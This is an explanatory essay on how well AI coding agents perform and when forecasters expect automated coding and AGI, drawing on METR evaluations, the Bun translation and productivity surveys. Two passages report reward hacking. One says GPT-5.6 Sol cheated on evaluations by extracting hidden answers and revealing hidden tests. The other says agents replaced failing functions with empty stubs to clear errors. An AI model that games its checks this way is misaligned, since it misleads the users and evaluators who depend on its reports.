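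The same curve can be used to estimate roughly how the model would do if a user needed higher reliability. This calculation is illustrative, not a METR measurement, and treats the 16 hours as exact. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours, so (16 / 3.1)^k must equal 4, which makes k about 0.84. A success rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which the formula gives for tasks of about half an hour. The agent's horizon therefore falls from 16 hours at 50% success to about 3 hours at 80% and half an hour at 95%.

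The 16 hours is a lower bound. If the 50% horizon were higher and the 80% figure stayed the same, the curve would be flatter, and the 95% horizon would be shorter than half an hour. With a 50% horizon of 32 hours, it would be less than 15 minutes.

METR doesn't publish a time horizon at 99% success because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result. If even 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent could not reach 99%. OpenAI's audits make this a realistic worry.

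An agent with a 50% success rate can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which jobs the agent always gets right could rely on it for those, even though its average looks poor.

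Time horizons have other limits as a comparison with human programmers. The professionals were new to each task, so METR likens their times to those of a freelancer or a new hire rather than someone who knows the project. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can do a day of a programmer's work, although forecasters often use time horizons to estimate when agents will automate programming.

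In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from late 2026, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. His main criticism is of extrapolating from the chart, not of METR's measurements. METR's own findings about messy tasks support the narrower point that horizons on real projects are likely to be shorter.

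### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't settle on a time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its early submissions included code to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

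| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR normally treats cheating as failure. This makes sense for anyone who wants working software, since an agent that steals the answer to a test has not fixed the shop's tax bug. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had tried honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with programming it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

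METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much better at software than other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the published report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Even an honest agent would be hard to measure at this level, because METR has too few long tasks and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Adding long tasks is expensive, and fitting a curve requires many of them. Suppose METR wanted to time three successful human attempts at a task that takes a working week. If half of the people who tried it failed, as they did on METR's longer tasks, METR would need about six professionals and might have to pay for 240 hours of work on that one task, including days of work by people who never finish.

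METR has started to use other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks. One was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

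METR's November update includes more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding. In one task, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results count against the claim from evidence, because if it were true, we would expect an agent this good at programming to have good judgment about other technical work too.

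Longer tasks, however, can make the comparison with humans partly a guess. If METR only estimates how long a task would take, nobody has shown that a person could do it in that time.

### Translating Bun into Rust

A whole software project can show more about an agent than a set of short tasks, though it's harder to score. One of the largest projects that agents have completed is the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust detects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

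Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust in 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making Claude look good. But some of his account is easy to check. Willison inspected the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer and found that it contained the Rust version of Bun, which means many people were already using it.

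Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

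The agents needed a lot of supervision. Within minutes they were undoing one another's changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. No part of the first version worked, and at one point there were about 16,000 errors to fix before the program could be built. When Sumner asked for code without such errors, the agents replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones. He then instructed the reviewers to reject such workarounds. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, looked for problems, and adjusted the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

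Bun's existing test suite makes more than a million checks, and it worked for both versions because it was written in a third language. Sumner merged the Rust version once it passed every test on every type of computer that Bun supports. Even so, it introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from the finished program, so the step was removed too.

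Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours, hundreds of times longer than any time horizon METR can measure reliably. This doesn't mean Claude's time horizon is thousands of hours, because METR doesn't count a job as long if people could easily split it into separate pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems, for example, are still one-hour tasks. Much of the Bun project could be split this way, and 6,000 hours of human work would be only about four hours per file. The files did have to work together, and fixing the connections between them took extra planning, but Sumner organized that part.

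The project was also unusually well suited to agents, because the old program showed what the new one should do. Nobody has such a complete specification for the shop's tax bug. Sumner also decided that Bun should move to Rust, that the translation should stay close to the original, and when the result was good enough to merge. One expert programmer with 64 agents did work that would otherwise have taken a small team a year. That is a very large gain for an employer, but it doesn't show that an agent can outperform a programmer without another programmer's help.

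### More code but few extra releases

If agents make programmers much more productive, there should be more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this increase in data on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They studied tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

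For programmers who used all three, the amount of code rose to about 17 times its previous level, and the number of commits (recorded sets of changes to the code) rose by 180%. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (new versions that users can install) by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a weak link. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to include and prepare the release, and these jobs limit output if people do them no faster than before. The paper expresses this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity near zero means one can hardly replace the other, and a very high one means they are almost interchangeable.

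A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how strict a limit this is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with both equal to 1 at the start. If they matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output also starts at 1. If C doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If C becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. These percentages assume that code and human effort matter equally. The paper's model has several stages, but in both versions more code soon adds little to output.

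The small rise in releases has other possible explanations. Programmers might be putting more into each release, which a simple count would miss. Or much of the extra code might not be worth releasing, as METR's studies of rejected patches would suggest. The study could measure quality only indirectly, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though the increase varied a lot between marketplaces. Total use of new apps in the three months after release had not risen in any marketplace, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The researchers could not tell whether the apps weren't good enough or people needed more time to find them.

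## Forecasters' milestones for automated programming

To predict when AI will outperform programmers, forecasters first have to define what would count. Some of the most careful definitions come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company and superintelligence soon follows. The scenario depends on the claim from consequences, that excellent coding agents would soon lead to AGI by speeding up AI research, so the group's milestones are about the programming that AI companies do themselves.

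### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the "superhuman coder", the milestone used in *AI 2027*. An AI company has one if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each of which completes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks are those involved in AI research, including ones that only a specialist at the company could do now.

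A company with 200 research engineers would run 6,000 of these agents. A task that takes the company's best engineer 30 hours would take an agent one hour, so together the agents would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of that engineer. This is far more than it takes to outperform a skilled programmer. Lifland and Jurkovic set the bar this high because they wanted a system that would clearly speed up AI research.

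The definition specifies the tasks, comparator, speed and cost, which is more than most definitions of AGI do. A superhuman coder has to implement experiments, but the definition deliberately doesn't require it to think of them or decide which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected the first such system to do both at least as well as the median researcher at a leading company.

### How long a task must a superhuman coder complete?

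Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler forecasting method extended the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best 80% time horizon was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. They then had to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would have.

Jurkovic's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks 1.5 months long on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. Lifland's was 10 years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take the best engineers about six months. He multiplied that by 20 to get the equivalent on METR's scale, presumably because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and the people METR timed were slower than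 the best engineers.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference to the date. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 250 hours, about ten doublings from 15 minutes. Ten doublings take 45 months, so the trend would reach that threshold in late 2028. Lifland's 10 years is 20,000 hours, a little over 16 doublings, which the same trend would reach in spring 2031. The 80% interval around Lifland's figure covers almost 14 doublings, or more than five years of progress. These calculations leave out several adjustments in the full model, such as the effect of AI on the speed of research.

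Lifland and Jurkovic also thought there was a 40–45% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. One argument for this is that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one day to two. But if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The model's time horizon would therefore be infinite by the end of 2028, however short it was at the start.

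The superexponential rule also makes the forecast depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on how the milestone is defined. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it only eight months later, after 37 months instead of 29.

The forecasters have a reason to expect the trend to steepen at some point. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that some future AI will outperform humans on tasks of every length, so its time horizon will have no upper limit. This argument doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that 10% is the right rate, and in 2025 there were too few data points to tell. The group's later model has a similar parameter, and Thomas Kwa writes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing it alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

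### From a saturated benchmark to real work

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a program run faster or writing a script to train a model. They called the benchmark "saturated" once an agent scored 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts. They then listed what such an agent would still lack and estimated how many months it would take to fill each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

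| Gap | What the agent must now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests, in up to 20,000 lines of code | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complexity | Do the same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
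| Parallel projects | Work on several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Work on the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Overcome any obstacle the forecasters hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The median estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, though the median of the total would be somewhat higher because each estimate has a long upper tail. So all three thought an agent could beat 95% of human attempts at AI research tasks and still be roughly three to six years of ordinary progress from the milestone. They expected the calendar time to be shorter because AI would speed up research along the way.

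The list is useful even for someone who doubts the numbers, because it separates abilities that a single score combines. The online shop's tax bug is a feedback problem, because nobody has written a test for the right answer. FutureSearch considered feedback the largest gap, while Jurkovic thought it would take only three months to close. Lifland and Jurkovic had little evidence for their estimates of this gap, which they based on how much worse agents did at RE-Bench when they couldn't make several attempts and keep the best one. They had better data on time horizons and costs, and said their other estimates were much less rigorous.

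Adjusted for factors outside both models, the median dates for a superhuman coder were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a bug in their code. The bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone and had moved the model's median by about nine months.

### The automated coder

That same month the AI Futures Project published a new model that introduced a milestone called the "automated coder", defined as an AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) instead described the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

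This version avoids arbitrary numbers such as multiples of 30 or a fixed share of computing power. The company would weigh skill, speed and price itself, so an agent could qualify by being brilliant but slow, or mediocre but extremely cheap. The milestone is harder to observe, though, because no company is likely to face this choice.

The forecasters still had to estimate what time horizon an automated coder would have. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median estimate from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated that time horizons double every four months, so that change alone brings his date for an automated coder forward by about six months. He and Lifland had also concluded that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032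 to mid-2030.

By August the group was looking for a better method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means engineers work twice as fast.

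### The uplift model

The simplest version of the model assumes that the added speed, which is the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If the uplift is u now, the milestone requires U, and the added speed doubles every d months, then

months to the milestone = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the added speed, which is the uplift minus 1. The added speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

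An uplift of 20 is a demanding requirement, because if AI did some tasks instantly and gave no help with the rest, it would have to do 95% of engineers' work to make them 20 times as fast. The full AI Futures Model puts the requirement at 32, but using that number in the simple model delays its forecast by less than four months. Lifland and colleagues think the method's main advantage is that people disagree far less about the uplift an automated coder would provide than about its time horizon.

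The result depends much more on the present uplift. The table below keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only that one.

| Present uplift | Source of the figure | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees | 13 | September 2027 |

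For their overall forecasts, the three forecasters combined the full uplift model with versions based on time horizons and revenue. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI had just paused some of its training for two weeks for safety reasons, so the real date could be later even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

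### How much AI speeds up programmers now

The lowest estimates of uplift, a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, come from a METR study published in February 2026. METR believes these numbers are too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

Anthropic surveyed its employees in April, and the geometric mean of the speedups they reported was a factor of 4. A similar survey seven months earlier had given 1.25. The added speed had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had privately estimated that AI sped up all the labor in AI research, including non-coding work, by a factor of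 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the uplift, but argue that this wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the bias had also grown a lot. It could have grown, because someone who hasn't written a program by hand for six months has to guess how long it would take, and that guess gets harder every month.

By October 2026, Anthropic employees were giving much higher numbers in informal polls, where users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If this were the true coding uplift, the simple model would predict an automated coder by February 2027. METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha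 puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). Employees had answered them with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025. Even if that is right, the employees could also be right about their own productivity, because faster programming is only one input to better models. For the same reason, a survey of personal productivity is weak evidence about the pace of AI research.

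### Removing the humans or removing the machines

Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, has proposed three milestones that can apply to any kind of work. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she explains them using farming. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and harvesters would sit idle and production would fall by 100%. If farmers lost their machines instead, she thinks production would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because production depends on both humans and machines.

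Cotra's first milestone is adequacy, when the AI could still produce some output without any humans, though the work might be very bad. The second is parity, when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. The third is supremacy, when removing the humans would increase output because they only get in the way. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human working with a chess program can do no better than accept all its moves.

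One definition of the automated coder is met when a company would rather lose its human engineers than its coding agents. This is parity for programming, and a company can reach it while still depending on its engineers. Suppose an AI company completes 100 software projects a month, but would complete only 20 without its coding agents and 30 without its engineers. It would rather lose the engineers, so it has an automated coder. But losing them would still cut its output by 70%, perhaps because nobody else could untangle its oldest code. The agents can't replace the entire coding staff, so they don't meet the AI Futures Project's December 2025 definition of the same milestone.

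Neither test shows that an agent outperforms a skilled programmer at each task. A company might choose to keep its agents because it can run 10,000 of them, even though each of its engineers is better than any one agent.

Cotra doubts that AI has reached adequacy in AI research. She expects that agents would get stuck within weeks if they had to carry on the research alone, though she isn't certain. She points out that nobody would notice when AI reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to agents that could only just manage it. Her best guess is that adequacy will come within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

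### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, a question much like the one that defines parity. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026. There were 101 respondents, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

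If a team's output is proportional to its size, these researchers' answers imply that 60% of the team with agents would do as much as the whole team without them. The agents would then multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, matching Greenblatt's estimate. An uplift of 20 would mean giving up 95% of the team. The true uplift could be lower than 1.7, since a team that had to shrink would presumably keep its best people. The question was also hypothetical, and a team might manage for three months without colleagues it would need over a year.

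In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This is close to the claim that an agent is worth more than a skilled programmer, but the respondents are themselves skilled researchers who would be directing the agent.

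OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed without help at the tasks researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so better models might not explain the whole increase.

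The success rate also depends on the type of work.

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

Surprisingly, the agents did worst at writing code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories that show the same pattern: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a request for code may be harder than a request to watch a training run. Still, it suggests that "automated programming" combines tasks that agents will take over at very different times.

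The agents often need help even when they succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report in the series, covers the months up to August and found that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nevertheless announced in the report that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

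Naam used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to estimate the length of real tasks on which agents succeeded 80% of the time. This time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference was expected, since experts can do familiar work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Lifland had already allowed for a factor of 20 between METR's tasks and real projects when he chose his 10-year threshold, so Naam's estimate is a bigger problem for forecasts with a low threshold, like Jurkovic's.

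If time horizons double every four months, a fixed 33-fold gap would delay the milestone by about 20 months. But Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

### From automated coding to AGI

The AI Futures Project doesn't regard an automated coder as AGI. When it gives dates for AGI, it means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its model, such an AI comes at least two stages after the automated coder.

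In the first stage, the automated coder helps a company run more experiments, and AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all of the company's AI research. In the second stage, these AI researchers build better versions of themselves until one matches top experts in every field. Superintelligence comes after that. In December 2025, Lifland thought there was a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years, which left a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

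One objection to the first stage is that good programmers can be poor researchers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis of Princeton and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The agents failed at the choices that the definition of a superhuman coder leaves out, but this is weak evidence about agents in general, because the test covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers.

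Research taste may be improving too. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Some researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another thought people still had better ideas but had "no confidence" that this would last.

A shortage of computing power could also limit the effect of automated coding. Researchers who can write an experiment in a minute may still wait days for the chips to run it. In Kwa's model, research output depends on labor and computing power, with labor raised to an exponent α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If AI multiplied effective labor by 20 while computing power stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of 20^α, which is between 1.3 and 2.9. That would be a considerable acceleration. Kwa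 still expects AI to transform research, because he assumes that computing power will keep growing quickly. His median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by 2032.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's study of Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration it found to AI use, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. However, Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would make its progress look like an acceleration.

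METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details could help others go faster. He also cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

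In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that if one naively extends the trend in METR's study, AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this. The study supports the first part of the claim from consequences, that coding agents speed up AI research, and they seem to be doing so before matching human engineers. It gives much less support to the idea that the acceleration will continue until AGI.

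The second stage has the least evidence behind it. Programming and AI research both offer quick checks on whether something works, but teaching a class or negotiating a lease does not. A superhuman AI researcher might find a way to train models for such work, or it might produce models that keep getting better at AI research but improve only slowly at everything else. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough".

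## The claim that coding agents are already AGI

The AI Futures Project places AGI at least two stages after an automated coder, but some people think today's coding agents already qualify. They argue that a coding agent can do much more than program, and that learning to program well gave language models the last ability they lacked. Few of these people believe that programming skill alone is enough.

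### The case for calling coding agents AGI

In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia published an essay announcing that AGI had arrived and that coding agents were the first example. Sequoia's *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". A person who can do this has some knowledge, can reason about it, and keeps trying until something works. Language models acquired knowledge from their training text, and from late 2024 they improved at reasoning by working through problems before answering. Sequoia thinks coding agents such as Claude Code then added persistence. Such an agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries something else, as a person does with any unfamiliar problem.

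Sequoia's main example is a recruiting task rather than a programming one. A founder asks an agent to find someone to lead his startup's relations with developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, but job titles don't show who is good at the work, so it looks for people whose conference talks have attracted attention. It checks which of them have a real following on Twitter and narrows the list to three. One has just changed jobs and another runs a company, so the agent drafts an email to the third. The search takes 31 minutes.

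The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that researchers trained every earlier landmark AI system, such as the Go program AlphaGo, for a particular purpose. Language models broke that pattern, and Sloan concludes that "generality has been achieved". The model inside a coding agent can also search for a job candidate or discuss poetry, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

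In their comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks look for breadth across fields such as math, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each, so their argument doesn't depend on coding. Johnson describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third. They see no reason to require a machine to do every cognitive task, since no person can and we still consider people generally intelligent.

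The four authors mention coding agents only in reply to an objection. In passages that readers quote at Daily Nous, they accept that even these agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they don't think intelligence requires autonomy, and they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked.

The best version of the claim combines these arguments. A coding agent contains a model with broad knowledge, it can act and correct its mistakes, and it fails at some things, as every person does. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls such a system "minimum viable AGI". The post lists what its author would have expected of AGI in 2018: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and being flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. He uses the latest models to write code every day and can delegate more to them than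 he would to a junior engineer.

### Problems with the definitions

These definitions make AGI easier to reach than the two common ones do. Sequoia's definition doesn't specify which things an AGI must figure out, how often it must succeed, or which people it must match, so a rat that learns its way through a maze could meet it. Sequoia admits that the definition is imprecise and calls it functional, meaning that it concerns what an agent can get done. But the same essay estimates that agents could work reliably for only about 30 minutes, and wouldn't reliably complete a full day's work until 2028. Few employers would consider a person generally capable if they could work reliably for only half an hour.

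Sequoia also has an interest in the answer, because it invests in startups and the essay urges founders to build products on these agents. Another investor, Marc Andreessen, has said that AGI arrived in early 2026, because AI gives him better answers than almost any expert he can reach, according to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'*. But an expert's job usually involves more than answering questions.

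The LessWrong post requires an AGI only to attempt most tasks, which is much easier than doing them well. One commenter replied that the author was judging the models mostly on coding, the area they were most designed for, and that they were much less competent elsewhere. Another recalled that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had seemed able to plan and monitor its own work when coding, but became confused on tasks only slightly outside that area.

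The *Nature* comment calls it an anthropocentric bias to object that some cognitive tasks involve a body. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that the *Nature* definition of AGI was itself based on what humans can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A person who can't program or draft a will is still generally intelligent, but a machine with the same gaps might not meet a definition of AGI that requires doing almost all cognitive tasks. The *Nature* comment argues more persuasively that language models have a kind of general intelligence than that they meet the usual definitions of AGI.

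Maudlin thinks the comparison with humans is misleading anyway. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but we would look more carefully if we knew that many people were making convincing imitations. Similarly, a brilliant program is weaker evidence of other abilities when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person, because we know that engineers built the machine to produce such output. This argument doesn't prove that the machine lacks those abilities, but it means someone has to check whether the machine has them.

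### What Brockman and Huang said about GPT-6 Astra

The most prominent announcements came with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 3 press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not include a claim to have reached AGI.

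Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year, when he said he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he told an interviewer AI was already superhuman at writing code but still struggled with some very basic tasks. He expected AGI to remain uneven, but for its minimum ability to be high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This threshold is useful because it depends on what a system does worst, so AI could be superhuman at coding, as Brockman said, without being AGI.

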